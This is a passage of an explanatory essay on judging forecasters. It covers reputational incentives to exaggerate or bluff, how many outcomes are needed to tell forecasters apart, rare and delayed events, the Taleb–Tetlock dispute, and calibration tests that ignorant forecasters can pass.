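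Later figures also count against the theory that viewers caused the bias. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts made between 2008 and 2010. They left out same-day forecasts, but the two studies can be compared on forecasts for the next day. The channel's summer forecasts had been 6.4 percentage points too high in the first study and were only 0.6 too high in the second. Its winter bias grew from 1.4 points to 3.2. If viewers' dislike of getting wet had been pushing the forecasts up, the push should have been steadier than that. The National Weather Service, which serves the same public, gave next-day chances that were slightly too low. (It usually left 10% chances off its website, and the researchers counted each blank as zero, which may account for some of the shortfall.)

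Whatever caused the bias, viewers were in a poor position to correct it. To reward calibration, people need to compare forecasts with outcomes, and viewers had seen the rain but had no record of the forecasts. The channel didn't archive them, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from its website every day for more than a year.

### Professionals who see their own results

Economic forecasters can look up both their old forecasts and the official figures, and many are still overconfident. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists every quarter how likely various outcomes are. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), an analysis of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they said they were 100% sure, they were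 right about two-thirds of the time.

A New York Fed analysis of the same survey was more favorable to short-range forecasts. It compared the forecasters' stated uncertainty with the average size of their errors and found that the two roughly matched for forecasts up to a year ahead, but that forecasters were overconfident beyond that. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) gives the period as 1982 to 2022. The different measures and periods may explain some of the disagreement about short-range forecasts, but both analyses found substantial overconfidence in at least some of the survey's forecasts.

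Merkle and Schreiber (2024), in *Learning to be overprecise*, studied over 40,000 forecasts from a 20-year survey in which financial professionals gave a range that would probably contain the result. They widened their next range after a miss and narrowed it after a hit, as a sensible learner would. But the adjustments were too small to make them calibrated, and the group was no better at the end of the 20 years than at the start.

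Economists disagree about how much of this is sincere. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) argue in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* that forecasters sincerely put too much trust in what they alone know. Broer and Kohlhas show in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that forecasters change their predictions too much when news arrives, which could come from overconfidence or strategy. As with the doctors who overestimated pneumonia, clearer feedback would help only those whose mistake is sincere.

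### Why reputation can punish an honest report

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in *Reputational cheap talk* that an expert who wants to seem competent usually won't say what he or she really thinks, even if clients see every outcome and draw only sensible conclusions.

In their model, an expert receives some private evidence about a future event. More capable experts get more reliable evidence, but at first neither the expert nor the client knows how capable this expert is. The expert makes a report, and the client later sees what happened and revises their opinion of the expert. The expert wants that opinion to be as high as possible. Economists call the report "cheap talk" because any report is equally easy to make and the expert can't prove that it is honest.

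Suppose everyone thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's profits will rise. An analyst has evidence that they will fall, and evidence of this kind points the right way 75% of the time. Consider 100 companies like this one:

1. Profits rise at 80 of them, and the evidence wrongly points to a fall at 20 of those.
2. Profits fall at the other 20, and the evidence correctly points to a fall at 15 of those.
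3. So the evidence points to a fall at 35 companies, but profits actually rise at 20 of the 35, or 57%.

An analyst who wants to be right should therefore say "rise" and withhold the contrary evidence. The client soon realises that the analyst would say "rise" whatever the evidence, and learns nothing from the report. If the original chance of a rise had been 60%, evidence of a fall would have made a fall more likely, and the analyst could have reported it safely. With evidence of this quality, the analyst can safely be honest only when the original chance lies between 25% and 75%. Analysts concerned about their reputations therefore tend to withhold evidence against a strong consensus, which is often the evidence a client most needs.

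Honesty is even harder to sustain when the expert can report any number, such as a profit forecast in dollars. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts then almost always gain by distorting their reports. In their main examples, experts shift their forecasts towards what everybody already expects, because an extreme forecast suggests bad evidence. Clients allow for this, so the expert can credibly communicate only crude information. In one version of the model, that is only whether the number will be above or below expectations.

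The bias can also run the other way. Experts who know how good they are may exaggerate if clients expect them to report their conclusions instead of their raw evidence, because abler experts tend to reach more extreme conclusions. A client therefore can't correct for the effect of reputation with a fixed discount. Reputation alone does support honesty in some cases, such as when nobody has any prior expectation about the answer. The paper also shows that a suitable payment for each report could restore honesty, but a client who can offer only a good reputation can't make that payment.

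In this model, competition between experts makes no difference as long as their evidence is independent, but Radzevick and Moore's sellers became more overconfident when they competed. The results probably differ because the model's clients know exactly what experts have to gain by misreporting and adjust for it, while customers in the laboratory bought more from sellers who sounded sure.

### A laboratory test with nested balls

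Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory with balls that had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. A computer tossed a coin to choose between two urns of ten balls. In one urn every shell matched its core, while in the other the shell's colour gave no clue to the core's. One participant, the reporter, chose in advance whether to report the shell's colour truthfully or always say "blue". An evaluator then learned the report and the colour of the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned that percentage of a euro, less a fixed fee.

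When eight of the ten cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell had good reason to lie. The core was still 57% likely to be blue, just as profits were still likely to rise in the example above. When only six cores were blue, that probability was 33%, and the reporter did best by being honest if the evaluator trusted the report.

Reporters responded to these incentives, though not as completely as the theory predicts. By the later rounds, those playing against a computer that trusted every report chose the honest plan 65% of the time with six blue cores and 34% with eight. Against human evaluators, the figures were 49% and about 37%. About 30% of the reporters facing humans were mostly honest in both versions, even though lying would have earned them more with eight blue cores. Another 41% mostly lied in both.

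The human evaluators judged wrong "blue" reports too harshly, which helped honesty. With eight blue cores, many "blue" reports were lies, so a wrong one was only weak evidence about the urn. After a wrong "blue" report, an evaluator who knew how often reporters lied would have put the chance of the informative urn at 44%, but the human evaluators put it at 30% on average. They were also too generous to honest "orange" reports that turned out wrong. Such a report proved that the urn was uninformative, but they still gave the informative urn a 17% chance on average.

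The evaluators' average ratings imply that a reporter who saw an orange shell could expect about 45 cents from lying and 35 cents from honesty, before the fee. With perfectly informed evaluators, lying would have paid about 22 cents more than honesty, instead of 10. Harsh ratings for wrong answers can therefore discourage people from giving the popular answer when their own evidence points elsewhere, but here lying still paid more.

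### Why experts don't say "I don't know"

Clients sometimes ask questions that nobody can answer. A good expert should then say so, but many have reason not to. Daryl Morey, who later became a basketball executive, recalled that the consulting firm McKinsey told him in a job interview that he wasn't certain enough of his opinions, although he had been honest about his uncertainty. Backus and Little (2018) tell this story in *I Don't Know* and set out a model of why experts so rarely admit that they don't know.

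In the model, a client asks a yes-or-no question. A good expert finds the answer if the question is answerable, and can tell when it isn't. A bad expert never knows the answer and can't tell whether anyone could. Experts know which kind they are and care only about the client's estimate of the chance that they are good. The client can check the answer later.

Suppose half of all experts are good, half of all questions are answerable, and the answer is "yes" 60% of the time. Of 100 experts with one question each, 25 are good and know the answer, 25 are good but have an unanswerable question, and 50 are bad. If they are all honest, the last two groups both say "I don't know". But an expert in either group would do better to guess:

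1. Of the 75 experts who say "I don't know", 25 are good. Admitting ignorance therefore leaves an expert with a reputation of 1/3, down from 1/2.
2. An expert who guesses "yes" is right 60% of the time. The client, who expects only informed experts to give an answer, then concludes that the expert is good, so the expert's reputation rises to 1.
3. The guess is wrong 40% of the time. The client realises that the expert was bluffing, but a bluffer could be any of the 75, so the expert's reputation is 1/3, no worse than after an honest admission.
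4. On average, guessing yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.73.

The third step can be challenged, because a client might treat any wrong guess as proof that the expert is bad. Backus and Little rule this out because good and bad experts who lack an answer face the same odds and rewards, so the client has no reason to think that bad ones bluff more. They acknowledge that honesty can sometimes survive without this assumption, but it wouldn't here. Even if a wrong guess reduced an expert's reputation to zero, guessing would still yield 0.60 on average, well above 1/3.

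Clients eventually come to expect bluffing, and a correct answer then impresses them less. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing behaviour, guessing yields an average reputation of about 0.47. That is still higher than 1/3, so every expert without an answer keeps guessing, saying "yes" two-thirds of the time and "no" the rest. A confident "yes" is then true only 69% of the time, compared with a 60% chance before anyone gave advice. The 25 experts who know the answer also suffer, because the client can't tell them from the bluffers.

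### Checking whether the question was answerable

Backus and Little's remedy is a difficulty check, in which someone finds out afterwards whether a question could have been answered at all, rather than what the answer was. The table uses the same numbers as before to show the average reputation an expert without an answer could expect. It assumes the client initially believes all experts are honest.

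| What the client learns afterwards | Good expert admits ignorance | Good expert guesses | Bad expert admits ignorance | Bad expert guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| The answer | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The difficulty check changes the choice for a good expert facing an unanswerable question, because the expert knows the check will confirm that nobody could have answered. Saying "I don't know" leaves the expert's reputation at 1/2, where it started, while a guess would expose the expert as a bluffer.

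A bad expert can't count on that excuse. Saying "I don't know" reveals that the expert is bad if the question turns out to be answerable, and leaves the expert's reputation at 1/2 if it doesn't. Each happens half the time, so the average reputation is 0.25. A guess of "yes" succeeds only if the question is answerable and the answer is "yes", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

So even with both checks, bad experts have a slight incentive to guess. Their guesses make clients a little warier of confident answers, which reduces that incentive. In the model's equilibrium, bad experts guess one time in eight. If no more than about 45% of questions were answerable, bad experts would have no incentive to guess.

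A difficulty check alone is less effective, because nobody finds out whether a guess was right. If experts also care slightly about whether the client makes a good decision, good experts are still honest, but bad experts guess half the time. If experts care only about reputation, even those who know the answer have no reason to reveal it, since the client will never check it. The client should therefore also check the answer wherever possible.

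The remedy is still theoretical. In Meloso and colleagues' study, evaluators learned the correct colour before rating the reporter, but could not separately check whether a good reporter could have known it. The model also assumes that good experts can always recognise an unanswerable question. This is optimistic, because real questions are often partly answerable, and the best available answer may be "about 65%".

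Backus and Little suggest that other experts could carry out the check by reviewing the question and the available data without trying to answer it. They recommend that organisations with many hard questions put experts under managers who are also experts, instead of judging the experts only by results. But reviewers may be lenient because they could need the same excuse later. It would be safer if they judged the question before they knew what their colleague said.

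Later events can also help, as when an extremely close election suggests that nobody could have been sure of the winner. For questions that recur, an employer can check old records to see whether anything has beaten the base rate. An employer could include a few questions that it already knows to be unanswerable, much as AI developers can include impossible tasks in training. It could then identify the experts who bluffed, without waiting for any outcome, provided they couldn't recognise the planted questions.

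## Count how many outcomes are needed

Suppose two advisers forecast the same series of independent events. One always says 70%, the correct probability, and the other always says 90%. In the long run the first will have the better Brier score, but after ten events the overconfident one has a 15% chance of being ahead and a 23% chance of being tied. An employer choosing which adviser to keep has to wait until luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap in their scores.

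### Telling 70% from 90%

Let p be the true chance of each event, which the honest adviser reports, and let q be the overconfident adviser's report. X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

1. On each question, the overconfident adviser's Brier score exceeds the honest one's by (q − X)² − (p − X)², which simplifies to (q − p)(q + p − 2X).
2. X is p on average, so the honest adviser's average lead is (q − p)².
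3. The standard deviation of X is √(p(1 − p)), so the lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)).
4. Over n independent questions, the expected lead per question stays the same, but its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √n.
5. A common standard is a test that finds a real difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. To meet it, the expected lead must be 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 to limit false alarms plus 0.84 to catch real differences).
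6. Setting √n × |q − p| / (2√(p(1 − p))) equal to 2.8 and squaring gives n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p)/(q − p)².

To tell 70% from 90%, the number of outcomes needed, n, is 7.84 × 0.84/0.04, or about 165. Daily forecasts supply that many in under six months, and monthly forecasts in nearly fourteen years. Smaller exaggerations take far longer to detect, because halving the gap quadruples n. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 660 outcomes, and telling 70% from 75% takes about 2,600.

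An employer who only wants to know whether to believe the second adviser's 90% needs fewer outcomes. Step 1 implies that the honest adviser leads whenever fewer than 80% of the events happen, because 80% is midway between the two reports. Comparing scores therefore means showing that the frequency is below 80%, which is ten points above the true figure of 70%. Checking the 90% claim directly means showing that the frequency is below 90%, which is twenty points above it. For this check, 25 outcomes are usually enough. If the adviser makes 25 claims at 90% and that figure is accurate, six or more will fail only about 3% of the time, but if the real chance is 70%, six or more will fail about 81% of the time.

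The direct count works only if the adviser uses the same figure often. It also tests only calibration, so someone who always gives the base rate will pass. To choose between two advisers who may both be wrong, an employer still has to compare scores.

### When one event decides many questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. US presidential elections seem to supply plenty of outcomes, since forecasters predict the result in every state. But a polling error that affects one state usually affects others. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work out how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and the errors in any two states in the same year have a correlation of ρ. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the forecaster's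 measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states reduces the first term but not the second. Rearranging the formula shows that N correlated results are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.2, fifty states would be equivalent to fewer than five independent results. Collecting the equivalent of 165 independent outcomes would then take 36 elections, or 144 years, instead of the four elections needed if state results were independent.

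Forecasts of the national winner are even harder to test. Grimmer and colleagues imagine that the same election recurs every four years, with a true 89% chance that one side wins. A forecaster who says 89% needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always says 50%. Against a rival who says 85%, it takes 2,588 years, or 647 elections. The stricter standard above would require about 1,900 elections. Good state forecasts don't show who is better at forecasting the national winner, because a forecaster can do better than a rival on the average state and worse on the few large, close ones that decide the election.

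Correlated questions also encourage gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a set of questions about US politics that mostly depend on an election with even odds. In the extreme case where the election decides all of them, honest contestants say 50% throughout and get a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers everything with certainty gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, the other half. The gambler's expected score, 0.5, is twice as bad, but the gambler has an even chance of beating all the honest contestants, however many there are. A prize for first place can therefore reward false confidence even when the underlying score is proper.

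Anyone designing a test should count the separate causes behind the outcomes as well as the questions. The questions can still be similar, as advised earlier, so that forecasters can learn. For example, forecasters can be asked whether it will rain on each of two days a month apart, which is the same kind of question with a different cause behind each outcome.

### Watching the scores as they come in

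The figure of 165 also assumes that the employer fixes the number of outcomes in advance and looks at the scores only at the end. Managers are more likely to check the scores every week and act when the gap looks convincing. Each check is another chance for a "significant" gap to appear by luck, so an ordinary 5% test raises false alarms much more than 5% of the time. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is almost certain.

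*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a test that remains valid whenever the employer decides to stop. After each outcome, the test gives a range for the average gap between two forecasters' expected scores. With 95% probability, every range contains the true average up to that point. The employer can act as soon as the range excludes zero. The test works even if outcomes follow no stable pattern and each forecaster is better in some periods and worse in others. The main version requires a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score.

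Choe and Ramdas used it to compare the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Vegas was better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. Being able to stop at any time makes the ranges wider than those of a test with a fixed end date. The method also doesn't make correlated questions independent. If one election settles fifty questions overnight, it is safest to average them and enter the result as a single observation.

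### Rare events

Suppose the true chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant is 1% a year. One safety adviser estimates 1%, and another estimates 0.1%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0396/0.000081, or about 3,800 plant-years, to tell them apart by Brier score. About 38 accidents would happen in that time. A regulator with 400 similar plants could collect that much data in under ten years if the accidents were independent, but a single plant would take about 3,800 years.

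The Brier score is a poor instrument here because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When an accident happens, the adviser who said 1% loses 0.980 and the one who said 0.1% loses 0.998. The logarithmic score, which charges each forecaster minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more sharply:

1. In a year with an accident, the adviser who said 0.1% loses 2.303 more than the other (the natural logarithm of 10).
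2. In a year without one, that adviser loses 0.009 less.
3. The honest adviser's average lead is therefore 0.0141 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.230.
4. The required number is (2.8 × 0.230/0.0141)², or about 2,100.

The table gives the same calculation for other pairs. All the figures are approximate, especially where they rest on only a few dozen accidents.

| True chance, honestly reported | Rival's report | Outcomes needed with the Brier score | Outcomes needed with the logarithmic score |
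|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 660 | 600 |
| 70% | 90% | 165 | 130 |
| 10% | 1% | 350 | 190 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3,800 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 39,000 | 21,000 |

When events are rare, the better rule reduces the number of outcomes needed by almost half, but it can't reduce thousands to dozens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) connects the logarithmic score to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test adds up the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities they gave to what happened, then compares the total with a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. When neither adviser changes their figure from year to year, this amounts to counting accidents. Over 300 plant-years, two or more accidents would occur less than 4% of the time if the true annual chance were 0.1%, and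 about 80% of the time if it were 1%.

As with the 90% claims, refuting one bad probability takes far fewer outcomes than ranking two forecasters by score. But no one will get anywhere near 300 independent trials for pandemics or world wars.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

With so few disasters to judge forecasters by, people tend to look back at each one and ask who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues describe how economists who predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and an official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

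If an adviser's forecasts are scored only when a disaster happens, the adviser can get a perfect Brier score by predicting disaster with 100% probability every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a skilled forecaster must either be honest and look bad after a disaster or raise false alarms.

They illustrate it with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, a huge exaggeration when outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. A third forecaster knew nothing about individual cases and always gave the overall average. The table shows their average squared errors:

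| Forecaster | All cases | Cases above 1.64 (the highest 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Overall average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who always exaggerated, was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Most of those cases were extreme partly because of unpredictable bad luck, so exaggerated forecasts came closer. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes.

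The same bias can arise in routine business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that asks whether its forecast was at fault after it runs out of strawberries by midday. On days selected because demand was unusually high, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low.

The remedy is to select cases by what the forecaster said. A regulator can take every year in which an adviser gave at least a 5% chance of an accident, including the false alarms, and check how often accidents followed. If the forecaster gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as flood heights, the regulator can also use a proper score that gives more weight to the dangerous part of the range but still counts the quiet years. In the simulation, such scores ranked the perfect forecaster first again, but they don't overcome the shortage of data. In a further simulation,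 when the weighted scores counted only the far extremes, tests based on them were often much less likely to identify the better forecast than tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score.

### The dispute over tournaments and extreme events

Tetlock and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, disagree about whether forecasters' good records in the IARPA tournaments are relevant to catastrophes. They once tried to settle the dispute in a joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). They distinguish yes-or-no predictions from exposures in which the size of the loss varies, and say that such exposures are much more vulnerable to extreme surprises.

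The disagreement sharpened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Taleb (2020) argued that it makes no sense to forecast a single number for quantities such as pandemic deaths, which are fat-tailed, meaning that their rare largest values can dwarf all the others. In a later paper with two colleagues, Taleb called using tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade".

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematical objection. A tournament question asks for the probability that a loss will exceed a threshold K. A risk manager needs the expected loss from events beyond K, which equals K times that probability plus the integral of the probabilities of exceeding every higher threshold. The integral can be much larger than the first term.

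Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 10,000 expected deaths. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to the square of the toll, the expected deaths from such a war are actually 20,000. If it is inversely proportional to the square root, they are about 1.8 million, even with deaths capped at a world population of eight billion. The 1% forecast is equally correct in both cases. Taleb and colleagues say that pandemics and wars have the heavier kind of tail, and conclude that skill at forecasting the probability provides no information about the expected loss.

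Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments asked short-term questions about events judged 10–90% likely and were never meant to measure extreme risks. In their view, the two research programmes serve different purposes. Better forecasters distinguish real threats from harmless cases more accurately, and policymakers then decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustrative curves, loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share.

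Tetlock and colleagues also argue that their critics need probabilities too. If a society must guard against every conceivable catastrophe, anyone with a frightening story can veto a new technology. Ruling out far-fetched stories requires judging how likely they are. They add that small events can give early warning of large ones, and ask what a prudent US president would have done if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

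Both sides make concessions. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested the methods on extreme risks. They also agree that forecasting such risks requires other tools, including probabilities for the whole range of outcomes and scores that severely penalize missing a rare event. In the paper that Tetlock and colleagues answer, Taleb and colleagues had accepted that some claims of risk are frivolous and had limited their call for precaution to systemic risks with fat tails. Taleb and colleagues also accept that yes-or-no probabilities suit sports and elections, but they still deny that the two programmes complement each other.

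Taleb's side is right that a probability isn't an expected loss, and that a good record on events in the 10–90% range doesn't establish skill at judging catastrophes. But "no information" is too strong, because the expected loss is calculated from the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, so better estimates of those probabilities would improve the estimate of the loss. Still, the highest thresholds can matter most, and no record can test forecasts about them. Distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance takes tens of thousands of outcomes. The early-warning argument is plausible, but there have been few catastrophes against which to check which warnings mattered.

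The same shortage affects track records of all kinds. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategy, which is designed to profit from crashes. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record proves nothing general, and noted that the hedge funds with the best records before 2008 were the most vulnerable in that year's crisis. This can happen because, as Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in *Calibration*, a fund manager can use derivatives to earn steady returns for years while hiding the risk of an enormous loss.

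### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even with unlimited outcomes, a calibration test can't reliably measure knowledge. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days if allowed to choose some forecasts at random.

Without randomness, the weather could defeat any fixed rule. It might rain whenever the rule gave a chance below 50% and stay dry whenever it gave 50% or more, and every forecast would then be badly wrong. One way of avoiding this uses nothing but the forecaster's own past results:

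1. Keep a table of how often rain has followed each forecast (0%, 10%, 20% and so on).
2. Find two neighbouring figures, such as 40% and 50%, where rain has followed the lower one too often and the higher one too rarely. If a figure already matches its results exactly, use that one instead.
3. Choose between the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error.

If it rains, the error at 40% gets worse and the error at 50% gets better, and if it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds in step 3, the two effects nearly cancel on average whatever the weather does, so the errors become small relative to the number of forecasts, even if the forecaster knows nothing about meteorology.

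More elaborate tests don't solve the problem in principle. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) covers any test that ends after a set number of forecasts and almost always passes a person who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, an ignorant forecaster has some random strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes are.

In the proof, forecasting is a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the opponent had to announce a method first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out the true probabilities and pass by reporting them. A theorem about such games shows that the order of moves doesn't matter, so the forecaster must also have a random strategy that passes without the announcement.

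These results may be less worrying in practice, because Sandroni's theorem shows that a strategy exists, but finding it may be hopelessly difficult. Foster and Vohra describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem on which commercial encryption depends. But the method above for passing a plain calibration test needs only a table and some random numbers, so an institution that pays for calibration alone could end up paying people who know nothing.

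The Brier score is harder to exploit because it also rewards discrimination, and Foster and Hart (*Calibeating*, 2022) recommend testing experts by it instead of by calibration alone. But no single score works as a pass mark everywhere. If rain were as random as a coin toss, nobody could expect to beat 0.25, and an employer who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether a forecaster with that score knows nothing or knows everything that can be known.

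### What comparing forecasters restores

When there is no other standard to judge a forecaster against, a second forecaster can provide one. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired level of certainty, within a fixed number of outcomes. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) tests whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. For example, on days when one expert gives a 30% chance of rain and another gives 60%, how often it rains shows which to believe. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others say.

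Both results assume that one of the experts knows the truth. Foster and Vohra note that if none does, all of them may still be able to pass a comparative test, so the winner may just be the best of a bad group. They also point out that someone who knows a rival's forecasting method knows the test in advance and can prepare for it. An employer should therefore collect forecasts before the advisers see one another's answers.

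The choice of scoring rule can also affect the ranking. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts that become calibrated in the usual sense also become calibrated under every proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. But the ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can reverse when the employer switches between these rules, because the rules weight kinds of discrimination differently. The employer should choose the rule before seeing any results, and should ideally choose one that reflects the decisions the forecasts will inform.

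An employer with only one adviser can construct a comparison forecast from the adviser's own record. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* shows how to do this in real time. Each time the adviser says 70%, the employer substitutes the share of the adviser's past 70% forecasts that came true. In the long run, the substitute's Brier score is lower (better) than the adviser's by at least the adviser's calibration error, whatever the sequence of outcomes. If the substitute scores clearly better, the adviser's numbers need correcting. To find out whether the adviser knows anything useful, the employer can add a second comparison forecast that always equals the base rate.

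## Deal with outcomes that come late

A weather forecaster can collect 165 outcomes in under six months, but someone who forecasts the state of the world in 2050 will have none for more than twenty years, however many forecasts they make. This delay harms learning, pay and selection for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help the others.

### What a long wait does

Forecasters learn from an outcome by comparing it with the reasoning behind their forecast. After fifteen years they have usually forgotten the reasoning, and so much else has happened that they can't tell which part of it was wrong. An economist who predicted in 2010 that a poor country would be rich by 2025 may have misjudged its schools or its politics, or may have been right about both and failed to foresee the pandemic. Writing down the reasoning preserves it but doesn't show what made the forecast wrong. The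 lessons also come too late to use. Someone who starts making twenty-year forecasts at 30 gets the first result at 50. If they retire at 65, the results of every forecast they made after 45 will arrive after they have stopped working.

Sometimes nobody can establish the outcome even after the wait. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reported in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that it was difficult to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts, because many were too vague to judge and forecasters had rarely put numbers on their confidence. Open Philanthropy also points out that a government agency may stop measuring the variable being forecast before the forecast falls due.

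A late payment is also worth less to the person who earns it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in twenty years is worth 1/1.1²⁰ today, or about 15 cents. A proper scoring rule stays proper when every payment shrinks by the same factor, so an adviser with no other interests would still report honestly. But delay weakens the incentive to be honest when someone else pays for confidence now. The earlier adviser believes 70%, receives $100 minus $100 times the Brier score from an employer, and earns an extra 20 cents from clients for each percentage point of added confidence. Suppose the clients pay at once and the employer pays after n years.

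1. Exaggerating by x (0.1 for ten percentage points) earns 20x dollars from clients.
2. It reduces the expected bonus by 100x² dollars, which are worth 100x²/1.1ⁿ dollars today.
3. The adviser gains most by choosing x = 0.1 × 1.1ⁿ.

The most profitable report is 80% if the employer also pays at once, 86% if it pays after five years, and 96% if it pays after ten. If the delay is twelve years or more, the most profitable report is 100%.

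Delay can distort reports even without clients if one answer arrives sooner than the other. Suppose the adviser sees a 70% chance of war within thirty years, and that war, if it comes, comes in year ten. The employer pays in year ten if there is a war and in year thirty if there isn't. A dollar is worth 39 cents today if paid in year ten but only 6 cents if paid in year thirty, so the adviser cares much more about being right if war breaks out. The most profitable report is 0.7 × 0.386/(0.7 × 0.386 + 0.3 × 0.057), or 94%. The employer can remove this bias by paying on the same date whatever happens.

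The simplest problem that delay causes is in selecting forecasters. A ministry that needs a long-range forecaster this year can't wait until 2046 to see which candidate was best, and by then that candidate may have retired or died.

### Long-dated prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers often read the price as the event's probability. That works badly when the event is far off. If traders can earn 5% interest elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents today (1/1.05¹⁰). Even someone who is sure the event will happen won't pay more than that, so a price of 61 cents can mean that traders are certain.

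Dividing the price by 0.61 doesn't reliably recover the probability, because betting against the event ties up money too. On a typical exchange, "yes" and "no" contracts together cost $1. A trader certain the event won't happen will pay at most 61 cents for "no", so has no reason to correct a "yes" price of 39 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 50% will buy "yes" only below 31 cents and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 69 cents. Between those prices, this trader does better by leaving the money in the bank, so the price doesn't reflect what the trader knows.

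The exchange can solve most of the problem by investing the stakes and paying out the interest. At 5% a year, a winning contract would pay $1.63 after ten years, and a price of 61 cents would again imply a chance of about 61%. Traders may still demand a discount if they could earn more elsewhere or fear that the exchange will fail before it pays.

Traders can also avoid the wait by selling early. Someone who buys at 30 cents can take a profit next month if the price rises to 40. But that profit depends on what other traders think by then, which may have little to do with the eventual outcome if nearly everyone plans to sell before it is known.

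Prediction markets and similar platforms have a good record on shorter-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so the result can't establish how well such platforms would do over decades.

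### Trust people with good early records

An institution that can't wait could test people on questions that resolve soon, then trust the best of them on questions that resolve late. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, has tried to find out whether this works. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group (superforecasters or experts), and finally joined mixed teams.

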